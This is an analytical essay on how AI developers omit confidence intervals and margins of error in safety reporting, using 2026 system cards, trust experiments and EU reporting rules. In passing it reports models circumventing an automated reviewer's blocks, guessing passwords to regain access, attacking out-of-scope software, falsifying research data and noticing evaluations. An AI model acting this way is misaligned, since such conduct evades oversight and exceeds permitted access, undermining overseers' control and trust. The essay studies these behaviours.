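Those flights had also produced warnings. Hot gas had eroded some of the rubber seals in the solid-fuel rockets. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials described this as "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were designed not to erode at all, and that nobody understood the erosion well enough to know how deep it would go next time. A count of lost shuttles would have recorded that flight only as a success.

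Challenger is weak evidence about how executives read risk figures, because management was defending its own figure. It is better evidence that a precise-looking rate can reach decision-makers with almost no data behind it. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If we treat the flights as equally risky, the exact 95% confidence interval for the loss rate is roughly 0.2% to 5%, and management's figure is far outside that range.

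*Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA analysts later recalculated the risk of the early shuttle flights by combining a modern risk model with what they had learned from 30 years of flying. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a press report on NASA's reassessment that puts the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. On those figures, the shuttle had about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss.

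The reassessment had the benefit of hindsight, including knowledge of faults that nobody had found by 1986. If it is right, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about ten times too low, and management's was about 10,000 times too low.

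## Where are confidence intervals lost between the test and the decision?

Aid officials in Vivalt and Coville's survey spent money differently when they saw wide confidence intervals, but overseers of AI systems often see no interval. The testers may never have calculated one, or someone may have omitted it between the test log and the briefing.

### From ten attempts to one phrase

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried an early version on simulated networks. In one test, the model started with access to a company's network and had to attack its way to a set goal. It succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. The table shows how that result is reported at each step on the way to a board. The last step, a briefing, is invented.

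| Step | What a reader gets | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Test log | A record of each attempt | Nothing yet |
| Results section of the system card | "8/10", with the test conditions | The interval |
| Executive summary of the system card | Opus 5 is better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5 | The count, the rate and the conditions |
| Board briefing | "Not the company's most dangerous model" | The comparison with Opus 4.8 |

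A briefing that reports only "80%" doesn't show whether the model succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts or 80 of 100. For 8 of 10, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so the model might complete this attack less than half the time or nearly always. For 80 of 100, the interval runs from 71% to 87%.

The simulated network had no active defenders, which made the attack easier than it would be at many real companies. But the institute limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and it expected the model to do better with a higher limit.

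The institute found Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly capable, while Anthropic's executive summary puts Opus 5 behind. Anthropic had good reason, because in its own larger test Mythos 5 produced working attacks on the Firefox browser in 221 of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 131. With ten attempts, the institute could have detected only a very large difference. Even if another model had succeeded just 3 times in 10, the gap from 8 in 10 wouldn't have been statistically significant.

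### How common the omission is

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of bias in AI hiring tools. Of the 28 sets of results in these studies, 21 (75%) gave only point estimates. Four included a measure of variability for every result, and three included one for some results. Wilson and colleagues could identify confidence intervals in only three of the 28 sets.

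The studies came from one earlier survey of one field, so the 75% may not apply to AI evaluation in general. But surveys of benchmarks have found similar problems. *BetterBench* (Reuel and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks and found that most didn't report the statistical significance of their results. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models.

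In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller, then a researcher at Anthropic, recommended printing a standard error beside every score. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, and the usual 95% margin is about twice as large. Miller also advised developers to adjust the standard error when questions are related, which more than tripled it on some popular benchmarks. He recommended comparing two models by analysing the differences between their answers to the same questions.

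Bowyer and colleagues later objected that Miller's standard errors are unreliable for small tests, but few people have defended omitting the margin of error. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. One of its criteria is that developers should report uncertainty measures and how many times they ran each test. Others cover the number of test items, the exact model version and the safeguards active during testing.

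STREAM is voluntary, and its first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend. A report also only has to include a margin of error, so a developer could presumably satisfy STREAM by putting the figure in a table that no executive reads.

### Eight results from two system cards

Developers in 2026 report confidence intervals inconsistently, even within a single document. The table compares eight safety results from the system cards for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra with the summaries at the front of those cards.

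| Developer | Test | Trials stated? | Margin stated? | What the summary keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Single harmful requests | No | Yes | "High" rates of harmless responses |
| Anthropic | Conversations about elections | 120 | Yes | Fewer failures than Opus 4.8 |
| Anthropic | Malicious coding requests | 61 prompts, 10 runs each | No | Comparable or better performance on agent tests |
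| Anthropic | UK network attack | 10 | No | That the institute ran tests |
| OpenAI | Simulated internal coding tasks | 54,218 | No | "Roughly half as many" serious flags, in over 54,000 tasks |
| OpenAI | Realistic workplace tasks | No | No | "Significantly less likely" to misbehave |
| OpenAI | UK test of attacks on outside software | 500 and 499 | No | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Falsified research data | 10,000 and 100 | No | Nothing |

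The election result has both a count and a margin, the workplace result has neither, and each of the other results has one of the two. The summaries omit far more, since none includes a margin and only one includes a count.

A reader can calculate a missing interval if the developer gives the counts. In the UK institute's test for OpenAI, Astra attacked software projects outside its simulated hacking challenges in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The exact 95% intervals are about 9% to 15% and 0.05% to 1.4%, so the clearer instructions almost certainly helped. For the simulated coding tasks, the 53% fall in serious flags has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69%.

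Nobody can calculate a confidence interval for the workplace tasks, because OpenAI's card doesn't say how many there were. OpenAI reports that Astra caused a harmful outcome in 3.4% of them, and in 3.0% after it received a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. If the tasks were independent, a difference that small would be statistically significant only with about 15,000 tasks in each condition. Without the number of tasks, a buyer can't tell whether the policy helped Astra at all. Unless the test was very small, the policy clearly helped the older GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%.

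The reported number of tests can also be inconsistent with the published rate. Anthropic describes 61 legitimate coding requests with ten runs each, or 610 tests, and gives Opus 5 a success rate of 99.82%. One failure in 610 would give 99.84%, and two would give 99.67%. A rate of 99.82% fits one failure in 550, so Anthropic may have excluded some runs.

### A decline that the summary left out

If a summary of Anthropic's results for single harmful requests drops the margins of error, an overseer can miss that Opus 5 probably did worse than Opus 4.8. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the company that deploys the model), Opus 5 gave a harmless response to 96.34% of the requests (±0.16 points), compared with 97.46% (±0.13) for Opus 4.8. The gap of 1.1 points is far larger than the margins, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The failure rate rose from 2.54% for Opus 4.8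 to 3.66% for Opus 5, an increase of 44%.

According to the results section, Opus 5 scored slightly below recent models, mainly because its answers about illegal drugs and eating disorders were too detailed. The executive summary says Opus 5 "performs comparably" to Opus 4.8 across the whole group of safety tests. Anthropic may reasonably consider the decline unimportant, especially as it was smaller on the company's own website, but a board that read only the summary wouldn't know about it.

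For elections, the summary omits the scores from the new conversation test, which show no clear change. Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of conversations both with and without the website's system prompt. Opus 4.8 did so in 93% with it and 90% without it, and all the margins of error were between 3 and 5 points. The summary's claim of fewer failures comes from Anthropic's qualitative review of the responses. Because the same sentence mentions the new test, a reader could easily assume that the scores support the claim.

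### What the ± means

The captions of these tables don't give a confidence level for the ± figures. A reader who mistook ±5 for one standard error would double it to get a 95% margin and think the result half as precise as it is.

The election test gives enough information to work out the confidence level. Each election score for Opus 5 on Anthropic's website comes from 12 scenarios with ten conversations each. If the 120 conversations are independent, a score of 91% has a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% margin of 5.1 points. Anthropic prints ±5%, which is almost certainly a 95% margin.

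The same calculation suggests that Anthropic treated all 120 conversations as independent, although each scenario was shared by ten of them. If the correlation within scenarios were 0.5, the margin would be about 12 points instead of 5. Miller recommended correcting for this correlation two years earlier, and doing so could easily matter more than choosing between the formulas he and his critics prefer.

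### No margin at 0% or 100%

Anthropic's table of single requests about child safety gives a margin of error for every score except those of exactly 0% or 100%. Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 100% of the harmful requests, so its score has no margin. The likely reason is the normal approximation, which gives a margin of zero when a test finds no failures. The same table gives another model's rate of refusing harmless requests as 0.12% ± 0.15%, a range that extends below zero.

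The margin of error is missing where an overseer concerned with rare failures needs it. Opus 5 declined all 300 of the single election requests that broke Anthropic's rules. If the requests were independent and each counted once, the rule of three would still put the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate at about 1%. An executive who sees "100%" beside a competitor's "99.33%" could conclude that the first model is flawless, when the second failed on only two of 300 requests.

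A phrase such as "fewer than 0.01%" can be mistaken for a statistical upper bound. Anthropic uses it in the executive summary for how often its internal monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to get around restrictions. There, it appears to be the observed share of monitored responses, rounded up. It leaves out anything the monitoring missed, and neither the summary nor the section on monitoring gives the number of responses. For a service with 50 million requests a week, any number of incidents fewer than 5,000 would fit the phrase.

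### From system card to launch post

Most customers will probably read a launch announcement before they read a system card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats the card's "roughly half as many", again without the numbers of flags. The alignment table in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 0.00% for Astra and 0.29% for Sol on an "internal circumvention benchmark", but doesn't give the number of runs for either.

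The uncertainty in Astra's 0.00% depends on the number of runs, which the two decimal places don't show. Sol could score 0.29% with one failure in about 340 runs, but not with a smaller test. If Astra had no failures in 340 runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.9%, three times Sol's score. If it had none in 30,000 runs, the bound would be 0.01%, and Astra would be clearly better.

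The two documents also seem to define failure differently. The system card describes a test of what a model does after an automatic reviewer blocks one of its actions. Sol, the older model, tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup. The launch post's 0.29% appears to be this narrower figure. If so, the post makes Sol look about 17 times better behaved than the full count does, which doesn't help OpenAI promote the new model.

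Another pair of figures differs for less obvious reasons. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target that they weren't supposed to attack. The launch post reports that Sol attacked it 48% of the time, while the system card reports 55.4% "at maximum reasoning effort". The effort setting may explain the gap. Both documents report 0% for Astra, and neither gives the number of runs beside that figure. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The warning is useful, but an overseer can't use it to work out how high Astra's rate could be even in this test.

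Some results are published with intervals. According to OpenAI's card, a table of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, gives 95% intervals in brackets. In another post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks and Sol refused 59%, with no margin of error beside either figure. The gap is so wide that margins probably wouldn't change the ranking, but they would still matter to someone using the remaining 8.5% to estimate how many jailbreaks Astra will fail to refuse.

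Press coverage of a result may omit even the failure rate. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026), an article for the technology site eWeek, opens with OpenAI's claim that the model is "more capable and better aligned". OpenAI had already made that simplification in its own overview, which introduces the results with the phrase "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". If a developer doesn't publish an interval, a journalist can report one only by finding the counts and calculating it.

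### Why developers leave margins out

Lack of space explains little of why confidence intervals are lost. Anthropic reports margins of error for five models in a single table, while OpenAI's overview has seven long points and no margin of error.

Habit and haste are more plausible explanations. McCaslin and colleagues point out that many separate teams run and review these tests, often under intense time pressure. Anthropic's card is consistent with this, since it gives margins of error in most tables in its chapter on harmful requests but in none in its chapter on AI agents. According to captions in the agents chapter, the bold type marking the best score ignores "the margin of error", but readers of those tables have no way to look that margin up.

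Some decisions also seem not to need a margin of error. The UK institute concluded that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. A single success is good evidence that a model can do something, so it hardly matters whether the success rate is 44% or 97%. Anthropic reasons similarly about the capability thresholds in its safety policy. If the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, Anthropic considers it less important whether the model has crossed that threshold, and may discuss the question in less detail.

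Although one failure can show that a model is capable of failing, this reasoning doesn't carry over to claims of safety, because a model can succeed any number of times and still be capable of failing. A company that allows at most one serious failure in 10,000 requests has to know whether the upper bound of the confidence interval is below that limit, which it can't tell from a point estimate of zero.

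The economist Charles Manski thinks analysts give exact predictions that their evidence can't support partly because their audience rewards it. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he criticises the practice and retells a story about President Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly answered an economist's forecast of a range with "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which predicted in 2010 that a health-care reform would cut the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years, and gave Congress no range.

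AI developers have the same incentive, and a commercial one too, but the two system cards don't prove that these incentives caused the omissions. Anthropic's summary left out a decline, which helps Anthropic, but OpenAI's launch post left out most of its older model's failures, which makes the new model's improvement look smaller. Both companies also printed unwelcome findings from outside testers in full, with counts. Hurried authors would probably produce a similar mixture. An overseer can ask for the margin without knowing the motive, though the motive may affect how readily the developer supplies it.

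### Errors that an interval leaves out

A developer could defend leaving out the confidence interval by arguing that chance variation is often the smallest problem with a test. For example, Wilson and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which a language model ranked equally qualified job candidates whose names suggested they were white or Black men. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a selection is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the other's. By that rule, 55.41% of the rankings were discriminatory, with a 95% interval from 54.11% to 56.70%.

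Wilson and colleagues then tried another common threshold, based on statistical significance, which puts the cut-off at about 67% instead of 80%. The share of discriminatory rankings fell to 20.72%. Changing the threshold lowered the share by almost 35 percentage points, while the original confidence interval was under 3 points wide.

The system cards contain similar cases. Anthropic and OpenAI both tested GPT-5.6 Sol with Gray Swan's prompt injections. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The tests used different selections of attacks, one of 1,130 and the other of 1,810. A buyer who compared Anthropic's 2.0% for Opus 5 with OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra would be comparing results from different tests.

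Confidence intervals don't account for simple mistakes either. OpenAI's launch post reported that Astra scored 63.4% on a benchmark of medical tasks for clinicians. Later in September, OpenAI found that it had misconfigured the test, and the system card now lists 64.7%.

A model may also behave differently in tests than in deployment. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs. The exact confidence interval is fairly narrow, from 0.10% to 0.27%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, and it did so in about half of samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

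These examples show that a narrow interval can give false confidence, which is a good reason to publish an explanation with it. They are a weaker reason to publish only a point estimate, which hides the same errors and the sampling error too. Sampling error can be large, as in the UK institute's test of ten attempts, where the interval was 53 percentage points wide.

Manski is concerned less with sampling error than with predictions that depend on unjustified assumptions. His usual remedy is to report the range of results that different credible assumptions would produce. Wilson and colleagues do something similar when they combine their two thresholds and put the chance of a discriminatory ranking between about 20% and 57%. The single figure of 55.41%, which an employer may find more convenient, is correct only if the employer accepts the 80% rule.

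## What happens when the uncertainty is stated?

A developer may leave out a margin of error because it fears that admitting doubt will make the overseer trust it less. Scientists, doctors and journalists have had the same fear about the public, and several large experiments have tested it. Numerical ranges did little harm to trust, while vague caveats did more.

### Ranges and vague caveats

Much of the evidence comes from five experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). Four were online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and the fifth involved 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

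In the first experiment, people read a short text containing an official figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the figure. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 for the figure alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal caveat.

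Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. They used the estimate that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. The table gives the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with people who saw only the 17% figure.

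| | Range | Vague caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number, four experiments of 2020 | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the number, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Trust in the source, four experiments of 2020 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Trust in the source, 12 countries | −0.04 | −0.09 |

A fall in trust of 0.15 standard deviations is small. A randomly chosen reader who saw the range would be less trusting than one who saw only the figure about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the range made no difference. For a fall of 0.55 standard deviations, the share would be about 65%. The effects of a range on trust in the source are too small to distinguish from zero.

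On the BBC website, some readers saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Compared with other readers, they thought the figure slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much. The pattern was the same for controversial topics such as migration, where people's views on immigration affected how far they trusted the figure, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

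As Kerr and colleagues acknowledge, these experiments don't fairly compare verbal and numerical statements of uncertainty, because the verbal caveat didn't indicate how far off the figure might be. Ranges have also reduced trust more in some settings. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (2025), Norwegians found health information less trustworthy when it combined a margin of error with a plain-language statement of uncertainty. The drop among Americans was smaller and not statistically significant. Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty raised trust, so a developer shouldn't expect it to.

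All these readers were members of the public, and most were judging official statistics. An executive might react differently to a company's figures about its own product. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), called for research on decision-makers because how an agency communicates uncertainty may change what they conclude.

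### Noticing a range but not its width

Readers should trust a number somewhat less when it is imprecise, and less still when the range is wider. But readers in these experiments barely responded to how wide the range was.

Van der Bles and colleagues halved the width of the range for some people and doubled it for others. The width had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the figure was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. In a UK study of 2,309 people, Kerr and colleagues gave some participants a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081. These participants rated the forecast as no more uncertain than those who saw 591 alone. Trust may therefore have survived partly because the range barely changed how uncertain the figures seemed. Aid officials and researchers showed a similar weakness, variance neglect, when they revised their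 beliefs.

A single hedging word conveys even less. Adding "estimated" or "around" to a figure didn't make people think it was less certain, so a developer who writes "an estimated 0.03%" has probably told the overseer nothing about the margin of error.

### When a forecast turns out wrong

Trust also depends on what happens after a figure comes out. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) studied this with inflation forecasts in *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper. A 2024 review had recommended that the Bank drop its fan charts, which surround the central forecast with shaded bands for other possible outcomes.

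The first experiment compared ways of showing a forecast to 300 members of the public and 75 experts, such as central bank staff and financial journalists. Both groups found a single line that didn't show uncertainty easiest to understand. But only half of the public group realised that they couldn't tell from it how uncertain the forecast was. The other half thought there was little uncertainty.

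People then estimated how likely inflation was to fall between two values. With a fan chart, about 50% of the public and 80% of the experts chose the right answer, compared with 17% and 6% with a plain range chart. These results probably exaggerate the advantage of fan charts, because the range chart showed only a 99% interval and McMahon and colleagues considered one of the wrong answers about it understandable.

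The second experiment tested what happens when a forecast misses. McMahon and colleagues report 1,600 participants in their abstract, but their methods section describes 1,600 observations from people who each took part twice, which implies about 800 people. Participants saw 12 years of simulated inflation figures and predicted the next three years. They then saw the central bank's forecast, as a single line or a fan chart, and could revise their predictions. Next they learned the actual figure for the first year, which was above or below the forecast by a small or large amount. Finally, they saw an updated forecast.

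At the start, 65% of predictions for the last year were within half a percentage point of the bank's forecast. The share rose to 90% after people saw the forecast, fell to 65% after the miss, and recovered to 84% after the update.

People who saw a fan chart initially stayed slightly further from the bank's forecast than people who saw a line, by 0.03 percentage points. After some kinds of miss, they stayed closer:

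| Kind of miss | How much closer the fan-chart group stayed |
|---|---|
| All misses | 0.01 points (could be chance) |
| Inflation moved away from the bank's forecast for the last year | 0.05 points |
| The same, with a large miss | 0.12 points |
| The same, with a large upward miss | 0.25 points |

McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy whose benefit is about five times its cost. That ratio is based on the most damaging kind of miss. The fan chart had no clear benefit across all misses, and after the updated forecast its advantage was no longer statistically significant even in the worst cases. The experiment measured people's predictions, which are only indirect evidence of their trust in the bank.

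The result still suggests a reason for AI developers to publish intervals. Suppose the invented assistant's developer predicts 15,000 serious failures a week and 40,000 occur. An overseer who saw only the prediction may conclude that the developer was careless or dishonest, but one who also saw the 95% interval, 3,100 to 43,800, has less reason to. If 300,000 occur, both overseers should lose confidence in the test, because chance can't explain a miss that large.

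Fan charts also made people slightly less overconfident, though most remained far too certain. McMahon and colleagues asked participants for upper and lower limits that would "almost certainly include the true value". Between 65% and 75% of them gave a range narrower than the one containing the middle half of past inflation figures. A fan chart covering 90% of outcomes widened people's ranges by about a tenth of the width of that middle-half range, while one covering 70% had no clear effect at first.

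### What "very unlikely" means to a reader

According to *Verbal probabilities* (2019), intelligence agencies and doctors often prefer to describe risks in words rather than numbers, partly to avoid false precision, but two people can have very different numbers in mind when they read the same phrase. The severity of the outcome can also change how people interpret the phrase.

*Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes how David Budescu and colleagues tested people's understanding of the probability terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. People in 24 countries, using 17 languages, read eight sentences from an IPCC report, each containing "likely", "very likely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". They gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the IPCC meant, and these were generally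 closer to 50% than it intended. Readers therefore tended to overestimate the probability meant by "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as at most 10%.

When Budescu and colleagues printed the numerical range beside each term, readers' estimates moved closer to the intended meaning. Hart and colleagues report that a separate table converting terms to numbers helps only slightly, and that readers' interpretations of different terms overlapped.

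Separate tables are also risky because organisations define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several scales, in which "very likely" means 90% to 100% for the IPCC but 90% to 95% for EFSA.

Even a reader who knows the definitions can't use these scales to tell rare failures apart. The lowest step on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability below about 1%. The invented assistant would produce 500,000 serious failures a week at a rate of 1%, and one every 20 weeks at a rate of 1 in a billion. "Exceptionally unlikely" would describe almost every rate in that range.

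Stating a likelihood in words may affect decisions even when readers know which number is meant. In an experiment by Bodenberger and Thommes (*Words or Numbers?*, 2025), people valued uncertain options less when they read the likelihood in words, including people who understood the words correctly. They advise managers to use numbers, but they found the effect at medium and high likelihoods, so it may not apply to rare failures.

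### "Very low" in the Claude Opus 5 system card

Anthropic uses a term of this kind for one of the most important judgements in its system card for Claude Opus 5. It considers the risk of significantly harmful outcomes from misaligned actions by its models "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Misaligned actions are those that conflict with what the model's developers and users want.

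The comparison shows a regulator which way the risk has moved. Anthropic thinks the risk rose with one earlier model and that Opus 5 hasn't raised it further. The executive summary omits the comparison and describes the risk just as "very low", so a board that read only the summary wouldn't learn that the risk had risen.

In the card's section on alignment risk, Anthropic calls the risk "very low" but doesn't define the term, give a time period or explain how much harm counts as significant. A rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million would fit the description, and so might a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic calls the catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible". A reader might infer that this risk is larger than the alignment risk, but couldn't tell by how much.

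Anthropic gives reasons for its judgement. Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release, and doesn't appear to be worse aligned. Monitoring of internal use found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception, but it did find rare attempts to get around restrictions. In one case, an early version of the model accidentally lost access to a service and tried to log back in by guessing common passwords.

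The model also showed elevated awareness of being tested, which could make its good behaviour in tests less informative. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. A regulator can examine each of these observations, but no accepted method converts them into a probability of serious harm.

### When there is no rate to report

The same system card includes a confidence interval for the model's overall capability. Opus 5 scores 162.1 on Anthropic's capability index, with a 95% interval of 158.0 to 167.3, based on combined results from 40 benchmarks. Anthropic has no comparable set of results from which to calculate how often its models' misaligned actions will cause significant harm.

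Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI lack the justification that policymaking requires. They reason that no past event is similar enough to supply a rate, and no theory is good enough to derive one. The argument is weaker for lesser harms, because incidents accumulate and people can count them.

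An unsupported number could also mislead overseers. If Anthropic had printed "1 in 100,000", many readers would have taken it for a measured rate, though it might have had no more evidence behind it than NASA management's figure for the shuttle. But leaving numbers out doesn't prevent unjustified confidence, as NASA's reliance on engineering judgement showed.

"Very low" is a claim about size, so it needs evidence too. The ways to express uncertainty that Hart and colleagues list include two alternatives, which are to report that the assessment is inconclusive or to give an approximate probability, such as a range the experts consider reasonable. A regulator could fairly ask Anthropic which range it had in mind, provided everyone treats the answer as a judgement, not a test result.

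### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two numbers for risks like this. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Lohn cites a study in which a group worried about AI put this probability at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. A single probability doesn't show whether such groups disagree about the evidence or about how much is unknown.

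The proposal uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining incomplete evidence. An expert divides 100% between evidence that the harm will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. Then

belief = evidence for

plausibility = 100% − evidence against

Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might also have stars. A person who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, the fraction of seen sides with a star.

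Now suppose that experts assess the risk of serious harm from two invented models, one of which has had much more testing:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested model | 0.1% | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Barely tested model | 0.1% | 20% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 80% |

Lohn calculates a single probability by dividing the evidence for a claim by the total evidence for and against it. That gives about 0.1% for the first model and 0.5% for the second, and a developer might call both "very low". A regulator can see from the plausibility figures that the second judgement depends much more on what nobody has checked.

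The main difficulty is that someone still has to produce the percentages. Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". The single probability is also unstable when ignorance is high. If the evidence for a harm is 0.1% and the evidence against it is 0.3%, the probability is 25%. If the evidence for the harm rises to 0.3%, the probability jumps to 50%, although the experts are still ignorant about more than 99% of the question.

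Combining experts' estimates adds a further problem. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. An analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe. If they are evidence against it, the experts partly contradict each other, and the analyst needs a rule for handling the contradiction. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the contradictory part as ignorance.

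| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

The same two opinions can therefore give a belief of 3% or 32%, which Lohn acknowledges is an important shortcoming. These results also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If both formed their opinions from the same system card, the analyst would be counting that card twice. In that case, Lohn recommends a different method that works more like an average.

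Dempster's rule can produce absurd results. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that faulty training data caused an AI failure and gives a software bug 1%. Another is 99% sure that the cause was an attack and also gives a bug 1%. The rule discards everything on which they disagree, so the combined result is that a bug was certainly the cause, even though both experts thought it very unlikely. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised this kind of objection decades ago.

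Lohn doesn't test whether officials would understand the two numbers, but expects the terms to be easy to adopt because people already use both words. The IPCC's terms were familiar too, and readers still misjudged them. An official could easily mistake a plausibility of 80% for an 80% chance of disaster. And if nobody has evidence against a harm, its plausibility is 100%, so a regulator couldn't use plausibility to decide which unstudied harms to investigate first.

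## What do regulators require to be reported?

As of December 2026, most rules on AI require only reports of individual incidents, not a failure rate, its denominator or its margin of error. Regulators could require developers to report all three.

| Rule | Applies from | What developers report | Denominator or margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, accuracy of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy levels and metrics | Not specified |
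| EU AI Act, incidents with high-risk systems | August 2026 on paper | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Neither |
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | August 2025, enforced since August 2026 | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | Neither |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Neither |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Neither |
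| US medical device reporting | Long established | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Neither |
| US guidance on AI-enabled medical devices | Not binding | Test performance before sale | Recommends confidence intervals |
| US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles | 2021 | Certain crashes | Neither |

### The European Union

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a rate. It sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and AI in some medical devices. Providers will have to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, according to myctrl.tools' copy of *Article 15.3*. An explanatory passage of the law, reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, urges providers to avoid misleading statements.

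But the provision doesn't require a confidence interval or a separate rate for serious errors. The two invented systems that both scored 95% could therefore carry the same declaration, even though one made only trivial errors and the other made 30 grave ones.

No one has settled how to measure accuracy either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

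Partly because of these delays, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the accuracy duty in July 2026. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A hospital could therefore still be using a system in 2029 whose maker never had to declare its accuracy under the Act.

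artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists the duty to report serious incidents as applying from 2 August 2026. Providers must generally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, but within ten days for a death and two days for the most widespread cases. However, the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the amended law postpones the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little to apply to before December 2027.

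The EU's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", such as the leading language models, must track and report serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission has published a template for these reports.

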